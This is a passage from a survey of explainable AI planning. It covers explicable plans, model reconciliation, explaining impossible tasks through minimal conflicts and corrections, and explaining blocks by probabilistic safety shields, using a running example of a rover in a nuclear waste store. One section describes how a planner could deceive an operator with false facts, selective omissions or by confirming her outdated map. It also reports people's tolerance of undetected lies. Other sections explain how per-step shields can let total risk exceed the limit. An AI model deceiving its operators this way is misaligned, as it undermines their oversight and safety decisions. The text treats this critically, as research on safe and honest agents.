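An agent can try to meet the operator's expectations instead of correcting them. An *explicable plan* works in R and is close to optimal in H, so it would make sense to the operator without explanation. Other definitions measure how closely a plan resembles the expected one. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes a planner that learned such a measure from people's ratings. In trials with a simulated car and a delivery robot, people rated its plans as more explicable than the optimal ones.

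In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) distinguish explicability from legibility and predictability. *Legible* behaviour reveals the agent's goal early to an observer who doesn't know it, while *predictable* behaviour lets an observer who knows the goal foresee the remaining steps.

The rover's usual route shows that a route can have some of these qualities and lack others. Suppose the operator has a correct map but doesn't know whether today's job is the full patrol or a single reading at A. The rover's first drive, to A, fits both jobs, so it is not legible. The reverse tour also takes 11 units, but it starts with B, which immediately rules out the short job. If she already knows the job is the full patrol, the drive to A is highly predictable, because the way to finish that uses the fewest units is by C and B, at 9 more, and every other permitted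 way takes at least 10. But if the stack is missing from her map, the same drive will lead her to predict that B comes next, and the turn towards C will be inexplicable.

Expectations also change as the operator watches. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) scores a plan by how likely the operator's model is to produce it, and updates her presumed beliefs after each observed action. Some participants in the rescue study relied on a similar effect when they explained a route the robot had already completed, leaving out facts that its success made obvious, such as that a corridor was clear. This wouldn't work for the stack, because a detour suggests that something is wrong with the aisle but not what.

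### Explaining or conforming

Behaving as expected may cost the agent time or energy, and explaining may use up the operator's attention or a slow radio link. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner choose a plan and an explanation together. The plan must work in R and be optimal in H + E, and the planner minimises

|E| + α × (C(π, R) − Best(R)),

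where |E| is the number of corrections and α is the weight that the designer gives to extra plan cost. With α at 0, the planner picks whatever needs the least explaining. With a large α, it keeps the agent's best plan and explains it.

Suppose workers removed the stack this morning, and the rover's map has been updated but the operator's hasn't. The rover's best route now costs 9, but the operator expects the one that costs 11. The rover can take its best route and report one fact, for a score of 1, or take the expected route without explaining, for a score of 2α. It should explain if α is greater than one half.

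Sometimes no available plan matches the operator's expectations. In a demonstration with a rescue robot, rubble blocked the path the commander expected it to take. The robot could take its best route and report three changes to the map, or follow a higher-cost plan that cleared rubble from a different passage and report only one. In the trial with 27 commanders, the robot's best plans needed 2.5 corrections and had a plan cost of 5.5 on average. Compromise plans needed one correction and had a plan cost of 8.5, while plans that fully matched expectations needed none but had a plan cost of 16.

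An agent can also include explanations in its plan, as steps that inform the operator. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) warns that convincing her each step is possible is not enough. In its example, a robot clears a passage that the operator also believes it can clear, so she accepts the plan as valid, but she still can't see why the robot doesn't take another route that looks better on her map. The planner therefore has to test whether the plan is also optimal in her updated model.

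### How far safety may give way to expectation

If every drive must satisfy the distance rule, the planner can't break it to please the operator. If safety is instead a penalty in a weighted sum, the planner will trade it against her expectations. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm that hands a box to a person. She expects it to use the nearer spot, but a cup stands there. Knocking the cup over hardly matters if it is empty but could cause an electric shock if it is full, and she can't see which it is.

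Their method works with policies in Markov decision processes, so it covers uncertain outcomes. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return in the operator's model, subject to a limit in the agent's model:

V(s) ≥ δ × V_best(s) for every state s.

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s under the chosen policy, V_best(s) is the highest return the agent could achieve from there, and δ is a number above 0 and up to 1 that the designer sets. At δ = 1 the agent gives up nothing. Applying the limit in every state means that it still holds partway through a task. (The rule assumes positive returns. If the best return were negative, a fraction of it would be better than the best.)

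The policy that suits the operator best in one state may suit her less in another, so there may be no single best policy. The exact version of the method therefore returns every safe policy for which no other safe policy is at least as good for her in every state and better in at least one. It first discards actions that are bound to break the limit. Then it starts from the agent's own best policy, changes one action at a time for the worse, and abandons a line of search once the return falls too low. Starting from the operator's preferred policy and improving it until it is safe would be simpler, but could miss some of the policies the exact version returns.

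The limit protects total return, which is not the same as safety. Suppose the rover earns 100 points for completing a patrol and loses 1 point for each unit of charge it uses. Taking the aisle past the stack has a 1% chance of knocking over a drum, which loses 1,000 points. The detour uses 11 units of charge, so it is worth 100 − 11 = 89 points. The route the operator expects uses 9 units and has an expected penalty of 10 points, so it is worth 100 − 9 − 10 = 81 points, or 91% of the best. With δ at 0.95, the rover must take the detour. With δ at 0.9, it may drive past the drums because she expects it to, even though the chance of knocking one over is still 1%.

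Hanni and colleagues state that this assumes unsafe behaviour brings low returns, and they leave other measures of safety to later work. A designer who means "never within 1 metre" should keep that as a separate rule and use δ only for what remains. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) extend the idea to agents that learn their behaviour, aiming to limit the risk both during and after learning.

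### When the operator's model is unknown

All of this assumes that the agent has a copy of the operator's model, but no one can observe that model directly. In a rescue, the operator and the agent at least start from the same blueprint, but an operator's beliefs about a nuclear store depend on what she has read, seen and forgotten.

An agent that is unsure what the operator believes can plan for several possibilities. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati attach a probability to each statement that the operator may or may not believe. With k uncertain statements, there are 2^k possible models of her. The agent can look for one explanation that works for all of them, or ask a question first. Suppose the rover's software can't tell whether the operator knows that the second corridor is open. It must tell her about the stack either way, but it needs to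 mention the radiation only if she knows the corridor is open. Stating both facts works in either case, though asking her first might make the second unnecessary. If she is still dissatisfied after the explanation, the agent should infer that its model of her is wrong and find out more.

More recent proposals rely on dialogue. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do not assume that the person or the robot starts with the right model. The person can interrupt when the robot does something odd, and the robot asks for clarification when the person does something it didn't predict. A language model then identifies which facts each side is missing. The robot either updates its planning model or tells the person the new fact, which the person repeats back. The process ends when each can predict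 the other's behaviour closely enough. They proposed an experiment about hosting a dinner party but reported no results. Both sides would begin with true but incomplete facts, so the experiment would not test the harder case in which either side is wrong.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for handling such differences on a wheelchair with a robot arm. The system infers the disagreement from the user's question, so it doesn't need a formal model of the user. If she asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model checks in turn whether the robot has that kind of object in its database, whether the action is available, whether the robot has located the cup, and whether the conditions for grasping it are met. It then reports the first problem it finds that explains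 the failure. The user can accept this answer or contradict it. If she contradicts it, for instance by replying that the microwave is open after all, the robot overwrites its own record.

Besch and colleagues ran 40 test episodes three times each. The explanations were correct in every case where the robot had failed to locate an object, but in only 78.79% of cases where a condition was unmet. Some of those errors occurred because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised that figure to 92.42%. The system's suggested fixes were correct 78.12% of the time. The researchers have not yet run a user study. Because the robot schedules one action at a time, the system doesn't explain why a longer plan is the best one.

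Letting the user overwrite the robot's beliefs is reasonable in a kitchen but risky in the waste store. An operator with an old map might insist that the aisle is clear, and a rover that accepted this would delete the stack from its model and drive past the drums. Sreedharan and colleagues stress that the agent's model may be wrong too, so it shouldn't automatically override the operator's either. Any fact that a safety constraint depends on needs to be checked against something independent of both models, such as a fresh camera image.

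Recording where each fact came from also helps. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) studied the handover of an unfinished task from one worker to the next. Thirteen students spent 10 minutes running errands for patients in a simple computer game, then wrote a report for a successor. A system converted each report and the game's log into lists of facts, matched them, marked the conflicts and kept the source of every item. The combined reports preserved more useful information than either source alone. A language model that directly summarised the same two sources preserved about as much, but introduced substantially more misinformation.

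The game log deliberately left out all dialogue, which guaranteed some of the benefit of combining sources, and no successor ever used the reports. The design would still suit a change of shift at the waste store. A report could show the new operator that the rover's sensors indicate a stack in the aisle and that her predecessor's note describes the aisle as clear, rather than give one account and omit the other.

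### Persuasion by omission or falsehood

An explanation counts as complete if the plan is optimal in the operator's corrected model, so a lie can qualify. If the rover falsely reported a flood in the A–B aisle, the 9-unit tour would disappear from her model, just as it would if the rover reported the stack. A separate requirement, that every correction agree with the agent's own model, rules out such lies. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a planner without this requirement could generate explanations that contradict its own model, and thus deceive people.

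Some people may not object to an agent that lies. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* summarises a study in which participants were generally positive about lying for the greater good, especially if the teammate wouldn't find out, but were reluctant if the liar would be caught. These attitudes are a poor guide for safety-critical work, where undiscovered lies do the most damage. Sreedharan and colleagues, who devote a chapter of their book to obfuscation and deception, doubt whether AI agents should tell even white lies. They add that people may be less guarded with a system if they don't realise it is modelling them.

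Omissions are harder to judge, because every minimal explanation leaves something out. Chakraborti and colleagues defend them by pointing out that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors. But the search selects omissions based on a single plan, and the operator may use her model for other purposes. After hearing only about the stack, she understands the rover's route but still believes that the second corridor is locked and harmless, so she might send a worker there with a key.

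Even a monotonic explanation can mislead someone who wants to change the situation. Suppose the A–B aisle has a stack beside it and a broken floor panel that the rover can't cross. Either fact alone justifies the detour, whatever the operator learns later, so the search may report just one. If it reports the stack, she may pay to have the drums moved and find that the rover still takes the detour. There are often several minimal explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

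Conforming to the operator's expectations can also deceive her. When the rover takes the 11-unit route because she doesn't know that the stack has gone, its behaviour confirms her outdated map, even though it tells her nothing false. The 2016 paper on expected behaviour describes reinforcing a person's wrong expectations as an extreme case of deception.

False statements are easier to catch than harmful omissions. If the agent saves the model it planned with, an auditor can check each reported fact against that model. To catch a harmful omission, the auditor would also have to know what the operator believed and what she was going to do next. If a store has three unreported hazards, it is simpler for the agent to report all three, whether or not today's route depends on them.

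## Why no plan meets every demand

An agent that turns down a whole request has no plan to explain, so it can't say what a step is for or why it chose one route over another. Suppose a power cut stops the rover's charging early, leaving it with 10 units of charge instead of 12, and it can't recharge at the dock during the patrol. The operator still wants readings at A, B and C, but every route that visits all three and obeys the distance rule uses at least 11 units. "No plan found" would be true, but the operator would have to guess what to change.

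Some planners can prove that a task is impossible and produce a certificate that another program can check. Fox and colleagues point out that proving there is no plan does not explain why, and Krarup and colleagues find the certificates unsatisfying as explanations. A certificate rules out every plan, but the operator wants to know which of her demands conflict.

### Minimal conflicts and minimal corrections

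Her five demands are a reading at each of the three waypoints, the 1-metre distance rule and the limit of 10 units. (The rover must return to the dock in any case.) A *minimal conflict* is a set of demands that no plan can meet in full, though dropping any one makes the others in the set possible. A *minimal correction* is a set of demands whose removal makes the rest of the request possible, when removing only part of the set would not. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses conflicts to answer "why is this impossible?" and corrections to answer "how can I make it possible?".

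| Demand dropped | Cheapest plan for the rest | Charge used |
|---|---|---|
| Reading at A | dock, C, B, dock | 8 |
| Reading at B | dock, A, C, dock | 7 |
| Reading at C | dock, A, dock, B, dock | 10 |
| Distance rule | dock, A, B, C, dock | 9 |
| Limit of 10 units | dock, A, C, B, dock | 11 |

Dropping any one of the five demands makes a plan possible, so together they form a single minimal conflict, and each alone is a minimal correction. Blaming only the battery or only the distance rule would therefore be misleading. The table also shows how much each correction achieves. Without C, the rover must go from A to B via the dock and finishes with nothing in reserve. Raising the charge limit by one unit would be enough, so it doesn't have to be removed.

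With only 8 units, the rover faces two minimal conflicts. It can't visit A and B under the distance rule, because that takes 10 units. It also can't visit A, B and C even without the rule, because that takes 9. A correction has to remove at least one demand from each conflict. The readings at A and B and the charge limit belong to both conflicts, so dropping any one of them works. The distance rule belongs only to the first, so an operator who waived it would put the drums at risk and still have to give up the reading at C.

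Fouilhé and colleagues state that the minimal corrections are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every minimal conflict. Once a planner has found all the conflicts, it can work out the corrections without any more planning.

### Finding conflicts by repeated solving

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, find all the minimal conflicts by calling a planner many times. They call one version of the search systematic weakening:

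1. Ask the planner for a plan that meets every demand.
2. If there is none, remove each demand in turn and test the smaller sets.
3. Repeat step 2 for every smaller set that is still impossible. Sets with a plan need no further tests, because removing a demand never makes a task harder.
4. Report an impossible set as a minimal conflict if removing any one of its demands makes it possible.

For the rover with 10 units, this takes six calls. The planner finds no plan that meets all five demands together, but it finds one for each set of four. The reverse search, systematic strengthening, starts with no demands and adds them one at a time, so it would test all 32 sets. It does better when the agent can meet only a few of the demands together.

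The method compares goals, so a modeller has to express rules and limits as goals too. For the distance rule, she can add the fact "the rover has kept its distance", which starts out true and becomes false if the rover enters the narrow aisle. She then makes it a goal that this fact is true when the plan ends.

Conflicts also help when a plan exists but leaves something out. In an example from Eifler and colleagues, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three. If a user asks why the plan leaves out the first package, the answer is that delivering it would mean leaving out one of the others. With 16 units of fuel, the conflict disappears. Eifler and colleagues prefer describing the conflict to showing one alternative plan, because the conflict holds for every plan the agent could make.

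### Excuses

The corrections so far all give up a demand. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) keeps the goal and changes the situation instead. In its example, a household robot is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. An *excuse* is a change to the starting facts that would make the task possible, so the robot could say, "If the door were unlocked, I could do it." The change must not alter facts that directly fulfil the goal, so the rover can't offer "if I already had the reading at A" as an excuse.

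The rover has two obvious excuses. It could do the whole patrol if it had 11 units of charge, or if the stack stood half a metre further from the A–B aisle. Göbelbecker and colleagues call an excuse acceptable if no part of it would be enough on its own, so an excuse that combined both changes would not be acceptable.

They also prefer changes that would let the agent do the rest itself. In one puzzle, a robot needs to get through a locked door, and the key is in another locked room. "If the key were here" is a better excuse than "if the door were unlocked", because the robot could open the door with the key. By the same reasoning, a rover whose model includes charging should say "if the dock had power" rather than "if I had 11 units".

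When several good excuses remain, they are ranked by a penalty for each changed fact. The planner can't make these changes itself, so somebody has to estimate the penalties. In a nuclear store, moving drums should have a much higher penalty than waiting for the power to return.

### The first subgoal out of reach

An operator can learn from an excuse what would help, but may not learn where the task fails. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) look for a subgoal that every plan must achieve but the agent can't reach. They imagine a taxi service that refuses to send one car for four friends. Any plan would at some point have three passengers in the taxi, which a new city regulation forbids.

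An impossible task has no plans from which to extract subgoals. The software therefore simplifies the task by deleting facts, such as which rocks block a planetary rover, until a plan exists. Deleting obstacles doesn't remove any plans, so a subgoal that every plan needs in the simplified task is also necessary in the full one. The software then restores just enough detail to make the task impossible again and checks, in order, whether each subgoal can still be reached. Its explanation consists of the restored facts and the first subgoal that can't be reached.

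Sreedharan and colleagues asked people to choose between explanations in a written dialogue about delivering a package. Of 39 valid responses, 94.8% favoured a short explanation over a list of three failed plans. In a second survey with 60 valid responses, 75.4% chose an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal, and 44.2% wanted an example of a failed plan with it. Both surveys measured preference and did not test whether participants understood the obstacle any better.

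Naming the first subgoal an agent can't reach explains a blocked door better than a shortage of charge. With 10 units of charge, the waste-store rover can take all three readings by driving from the dock to A, C and B, which leaves 2 units. The dock is 3 units away, so it is the first subgoal the rover can't reach. An operator might conclude that something is wrong with the drive home, although saving one unit anywhere on the route would solve the problem.

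### Quantities that change continuously

A *hybrid system* combines separate moves with quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery that drains faster on some floors than on others. Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), extends these explanations to such systems.

One of his examples is a warehouse robot with 10 units of charge. The human's map omits some obstacles and some oil spills, where the battery drains at 4 units per unit of time instead of 2. Sarwar's software takes each route that looks possible on the human's map and first checks whether the robot's map contains it. If it does, the software writes equations for the battery in every cell on the route:

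c_out = c_in − r × t, with c_in and c_out both at least 0.1.

Here c_in and c_out are the charge on entering and leaving the cell, r is the drain rate and t is the time spent there. A solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints along the route or returns an *irreducible infeasible set*, a minimal set of equations and inequalities that cannot all hold together. The software then identifies the stretch of the route that this set describes. In the example, that stretch is two oily cells that the robot must cross before it reaches the charging station.

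Each such conflict explains the failure of one route, and finding one took 0.2 seconds on average. Showing that every route fails took 1,387 seconds on average, and more than three and a half hours in the largest test, which had 98,862 candidate routes.

Sarwar's other method finds places that every route must visit. It lists all routes up to a set length, finds the longest sequence of places they share, and tests in order whether the agent can reach each one. In a planetary example with 10 units of charge, the rover must pass through eight such places and can't reach the sixth. The two cells before it are on slopes, where the battery drains at three times the normal rate. The software reports only where the charge runs out, so an engineer still has to connect the failure to the slopes. On two standard test problems, the routes shared only the start and the goal, so the method could explain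 only that the goal was unreachable.

Continuous quantities also make it harder to know that a task is impossible. No algorithm can settle every planning problem for hybrid systems, so a planner may fail even when a plan exists. Sarwar therefore checks only whether there is a plan with at most k steps. His program allows a small error in the numbers. If it finds no plan even then, it reports that none of that length exists. If it finds one, it tightens the tolerance and tries again. At a set limit, it stops and reports that it can't explain the failure. In one test, ruling out plans of up to 10 steps took 9 minutes, and ruling out those of up to 13 steps took 67 minutes.

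To report its results accurately, an agent needs three possible answers: a plan, a proof that no plan exists within a stated bound, and "unknown". The nurse-scheduling program that stopped after 5 seconds and reported that no schedule was possible should have returned "unknown".

### Should a safety rule be on the list?

For the rover with 10 units, waiving the distance rule looks like the best correction. The rover can then deliver all three readings immediately with a unit to spare, while every other option loses a reading or means waiting for power. But a search for minimal corrections doesn't distinguish safety rules from wishes. If the agent lists this waiver alongside the other corrections, it presents the safety rule as negotiable, and an operator in a hurry may well agree to waive it.

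Leaving the rule out altogether has its own problems. "Ten units are not enough for A, B and C" is false, since 9 units are enough through the narrow aisle. An operator who noticed this could reasonably stop trusting the rover's refusals, and she might never learn why the rule matters to her request. Safety rules can also be badly set, and if someone chose the 1-metre limit for a larger machine, the people responsible for it need to know which tasks it stops the rover from doing.

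The agent should therefore give the rule as a reason for the refusal without offering to break it: "I can't take all three readings with 10 units while staying 1 metre from the drums. I can leave out one reading, or wait until I have 11 units." It could add that moving the stack would help, because that would satisfy the rule.

Eifler and colleagues' model separates hard goals, which every plan must achieve, from soft goals, which a plan may give up. Making the distance rule hard keeps it out of every correction but also removes it from the conflict, which then consists of the three readings and the charge limit. It is better to search for conflicts among all five demands, mark the rule as protected, and delete any correction that contains it. The remaining corrections are the same as those the planner would find if the rule were hard. With 8 units, this deletes "waive the distance rule and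 skip C" and leaves the other three. If no correction remains, the agent should report that it has no permitted option and refer the matter to whoever is responsible for the rule.

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar division in a telephone network. The service agreement requires a delay of no more than 25 milliseconds, and the software also tries to limit the number of hops between machines. When it finds no route, it can show which constraints clash and suggest allowing more hops while keeping the agreed delay limit.

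The operator's conversation with the agent shouldn't change which demands are protected. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, users choose which goals to enforce, and a language model translates their questions for the planner. The model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. Most of the errors only led to requests for clarification, but a similar misreading that removed protection from a safety rule could send the rover past the drums.

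### How long an answer takes

The number of sets to test can double with each extra demand, so five demands give 32 sets and 19 give 524,288. Each test is a separate planning problem, and to show that a set is impossible, the planner has to rule out every plan. Eifler and colleagues found the full analysis reasonably feasible on standard problems. Questions about one goal were much easier to answer because they fix part of the set. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) reports far faster algorithms, though the worst case is unchanged. The time needed to find unreachable subgoals also varies widely, with averages from 0.8 seconds for an elevator problem to 365 seconds for a planetary rover problem.

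Even a fast planner may find too many conflicts for a person to read. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals, which together had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. About half the participants chose questions from a fixed list, and the others could type their own to a language model that summarised the conflicts. Both groups took about 14 minutes and scored nearly the same, 20.5 and 20.8 points out of 27. People who used the language model found the explanations more helpful, but the researchers did not measure whether its summaries were correct.

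An agent under time pressure can look for just one conflict. It removes each demand in turn, leaves it out if the rest are still impossible, and restores it otherwise. For 19 demands, that takes 20 calls to the planner, including the first. Which conflict the agent finds depends on the order in which it removes the demands. With 8 units, a rover that removes the distance rule first will report a conflict between the three readings and the charge limit. The operator may then drop C and find that A and B are still impossible under the distance rule. The agent should check that a correction works before suggesting it.

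*RADAR-X* (2020), a planning interface, avoids some of this by showing the largest parts of a user's suggestion that the planner can carry out, after testing each for solvability. For the waste store, the planner can also prepare answers before the patrol by storing the least charge needed for each set of readings. The rover can compare those amounts with its charge when it leaves. They no longer apply once the rover is under way, because they assume that it starts from the dock with no readings taken.

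## Why an action was blocked as too risky

A safety component may block an action as too risky even when the agent's plan meets every demand. Every drive in the waste store carries some chance of a wheel slip, so a rover that was allowed no risk could never leave the dock. Designers therefore set a limit on the probability of harm. When an action exceeds that limit, the operator needs to know the calculated risk, the period it covers and the assumptions made about the agent's later behaviour.

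### Risk, threshold and shield

A *shield* is a component that blocks actions whose computed risk of breaking a safety constraint is too high. It takes its figures from a world model, usually a Markov decision process that covers only the parts of the task that affect safety. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define risk in two steps:

risk(s, h) = the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s

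risk(s, a, h) = the sum, over every possible next state s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

Here h is the *horizon*, the number of future steps included in the calculation, which can be infinite. The risk of an action is therefore the chance of harm if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. Suppose a drive has a 0.02 chance of hitting a drum and otherwise ends at a spot where even the safest behaviour carries a risk of 0.01. The risk of the drive is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03.

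The designer chooses a threshold, ε, and the shield blocks any action whose risk is above it. If the agent picks from a short list of actions, the shield can remove the ones above the threshold. If the agent chooses a continuous quantity such as speed, the shield can change it to a permitted value (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) distinguishes shields that filter the options before the agent chooses from shields that check its choice afterwards. A shield that checks afterwards can log both the action the agent proposed and the one that replaced it. When a shield filters first, the agent never proposes the blocked action, so the operator can learn why it was unavailable only if the system saves the shield's list or computes it again.

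Rieder and colleagues use the risk figures to sort every state into one of four classes:

| Class of state | Risk of the available actions | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All at or below ε | Every action |
| Critical | Some at or below ε, some above | Only those at or below ε |
| Dangerous | All above ε, but no violation yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | A violation has already happened | Nothing |

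An agent can reach a dangerous state because a threshold above zero lets it take some risks. The shield then allows an action that it would have blocked elsewhere, so "allowed" does not always mean "below the limit". Designers can also set a fixed fallback for these states, such as braking.

### From the state to the consequences

A shield is usually a large table that lists the permitted actions for each state but not the reasons for them. Rieder and colleagues turn it into *decision trees*, series of yes-or-no tests that end in a label. In their example, a vehicle at position 3 is approaching an object at position 7. An operator who asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed can get an answer at three levels of detail.

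The first tree explains why the situation is risky. The gap is between 3 and 10 metres, which makes the state critical. A second tree covers only the states in that branch and shows which actions are allowed. Because the gap is under 5 metres, the vehicle must brake. With a larger gap, it could also have kept its speed. If the operator wants to know what would have happened if the vehicle had kept its speed, the software builds an *execution tree* of possible consequences. The vehicle would reach position 5 with the object still at 7, and even if it braked from there, the gap would close to zero within two steps.

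The designers can build the first tree before the agent starts work. The software computes the other two when someone asks. To build the execution tree, it starts from the blocked action, assumes the agent takes the safest available action at every later step, and collects the most probable sequences that end in harm. It stops when their combined probability passes the threshold.

Rieder and colleagues tried this on a grid of slippery ice with holes. Each move has a 0.05 chance of sending the agent in the wrong direction, the horizon is infinite and the threshold is 0.075. At one position, the shield blocked a move to the north, and the execution tree contained sequences ending in a hole with a total probability of 0.08. Since the search stops once it has enough evidence, 0.08 is a lower bound on the risk of that move. An operator considering an override should also see the full risk, which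 the shield has already computed.

The largest test was a simulated three-lane highway on which the car could change its speed. The shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single decision tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the first-level tree had 57 and the second-level trees averaged 45. The trees are much smaller than the table, and an operator has to follow only one path through each. But the threshold in this test was zero, so the trees summarised a rule against any risk of breaking the safe distance and did not have to separate small risks from larger ones.

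The gain from splitting the explanation into levels varies a lot. On a two-lane highway with fixed speeds, the single tree and the first-level tree both had 7 nodes. With variable speeds on two lanes, the second-level trees averaged 33 nodes, mainly because one of them had 81. The operator would therefore get a long explanation in the situation that was hardest to describe. On the ice, the trees grew when more holes were close together, because critical and dangerous states became harder to tell apart.

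The first-level tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does, which makes it more faithful than most explanations of learned systems. But a tree could sort states correctly by their coordinates, and the operator may still not understand why column 6 is unsafe. Rieder and colleagues avoid this by supplying tests that people can understand, such as the distance to the nearest hole. They report that one more hand-made test would have made the three-lane tree drastically smaller, but writing such tests requires knowledge of the domain.

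The explainability of these trees was measured by counting nodes, and a user study was left to future work. It is therefore unknown whether operators understand the trees, or whether the trees help them decide when to overrule a shield. The trees explain only why an action was blocked. The agent's choice among the permitted actions depends on its policy, and decision trees that imitate a whole policy are a separate method.

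### When the world model is wrong or uncertain

The shield and all three levels of explanation rely on the same world model, so they share its mistakes. If the rover's model gives a 0.05 chance of sliding on a floor that is now wet, and the true chance is 0.15, the shield will allow the drive and the explanation will support that decision. A more detailed explanation can't expose the error, because the execution tree uses the same wrong probability. To catch it, the operator needs to see what the model assumes about the floor.

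Some shields learn their model from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that keeps changing as the agent collects data. Such a shield might let a rover drive down an aisle on Monday and block it on Tuesday, even though nothing in the aisle has changed. "The risk is above the limit" would be true on Tuesday, but the operator would also need to know that the risk estimate had changed and which observations changed it.

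A shield can also account for uncertainty in the probabilities. The one in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range for each probability and evaluates an action by the worst case in that range. Suppose the rover's chance of sliding is between 0.03 and 0.09, and the threshold is 0.075. The shield blocks the drive, even though the middle of the range, 0.06, would pass. The explanation should be that the risk could be as high as 0.09, because the operator can then ask for more measurements of the floor, which would make no sense if the risk were known to be 0.09.

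### Two permitted metres and a forbidden passage

A more awkward problem can arise even when the world model is correct. Suppose the floor of the A–C aisle is uneven for two successive metres. The rover has a 0.05 chance of sliding into a drum on each metre, but between the two it can stop safely and wait for somebody to fetch it. The threshold is 0.075, and the horizon covers the rest of the patrol.

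The risk of driving the first metre is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, because the safest action at the midpoint is to stop, which carries no risk. From there, driving the second metre also has a risk of 0.05. The shield allows both. But the chance of crossing both metres without a collision is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the rover has a 0.0975 chance of hitting a drum during the whole passage, well above the threshold.

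If the rover can only drive or stop, Rieder and colleagues' first-level tree would label both positions safe. Each label would be correct by definition, and there would be no blocked action to explain. But an operator who read the labels in sequence would wrongly conclude that the drive from A to C stays within the limit.

The problem is the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step. The rover's plan does not include stopping at the midpoint, but the shield allows the drive because the rover could stop there safely. Without that option, the risk of the first metre would include the risk of the second and come to 0.0975, so the shield would block the drive at the start. If the drive were ten such metres with a safe stop after each, every metre would pass the same threshold, but the total risk would be about 0.40. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe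 Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes its own shield as allowing actions that can meet the threshold "when ignoring past risk".

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield that checks each step separately. The test used a power-management task in which the permitted probability of reaching a bad state was 0.01. When the agent ignored safety, the shield blocked none of its actions, and the probability of reaching a bad state stayed at 0.479.

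One remedy is to track the remaining risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a risk allowance to each state. The probability-weighted average of the next states' allowances cannot exceed the current allowance, and a collision counts as 1. The rover begins with 0.075. If q is its allowance at the midpoint, then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × q can be at most 0.075, so q is at most about 0.026. The second metre needs 0.05, so the shield blocks it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this method keeps the total probability of collision within the limit, provided that the safety part of the world model is correct. *ProSh* tracks expected cost in a similar way for agents that start without a known model.

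Another remedy is to divide the limit among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that the whole run stays within the limit if the steps' budgets add up to no more than that limit and a safe fallback policy meets it from the start. With a budget of 0.0375 for each metre, the rover may not enter the passage at all.

| Rule | First metre | Second metre | Chance of hitting a drum |
|---|---|---|---|
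| Threshold of 0.075 on each action | allowed | allowed | 0.0975 |
| Allowance of 0.075 for the whole run | allowed | blocked | 0.05 |
| Separate budgets of 0.0375 | blocked | not reached | 0 |

Under the second rule, the explanation has to mention what the rover did earlier. The second metre is no riskier than the first, and the shield blocks it only because the rover has already used most of its allowance. The block also leaves the rover stranded between the drums. An agent that plans with the allowance in mind can foresee this and avoid the A–C aisle by returning to the dock after A, which uses all 12 units of charge. The operator will then ask why the rover chose a route that leaves no charge in reserve, and the answer has to give the risk of the whole passage through the aisle, because the risk of a single metre would not explain the choice.

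Tracking risk along the agent's route doesn't always work when chance decides which route the agent takes. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent lands in one of two states with equal probability and can choose a disastrous action in either. The probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one state stays within this limit, but choosing it in both makes disaster certain. The shield's decision is based only on the state the agent reached. If it allows the action whenever the agent could still be safe in the other state, it allows disaster in both. To guarantee the limit, it must block the action in at least one state, which interferes with an agent that would choose disaster only there and was therefore within the limit.

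Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task in which no shield can both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy. So a full explanation of a block may include what the agent was allowed to do in a situation that never arose.

Their solution starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then adds permissions one at a time as long as the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In a drone-delivery test with a limit of 0.2, the final shield allowed 65.6% of an agent's choices, compared with 20.7% for the initial shield. But the permissions depend on the order in which the software considers them, so an action may be blocked because another risky action already has that part of the limit. An operator may find this explanation hard to accept, even though it is true. A version that learns while the agent works also blocks a new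 choice the first time it appears and may allow it on the next run.

### The price of a limit

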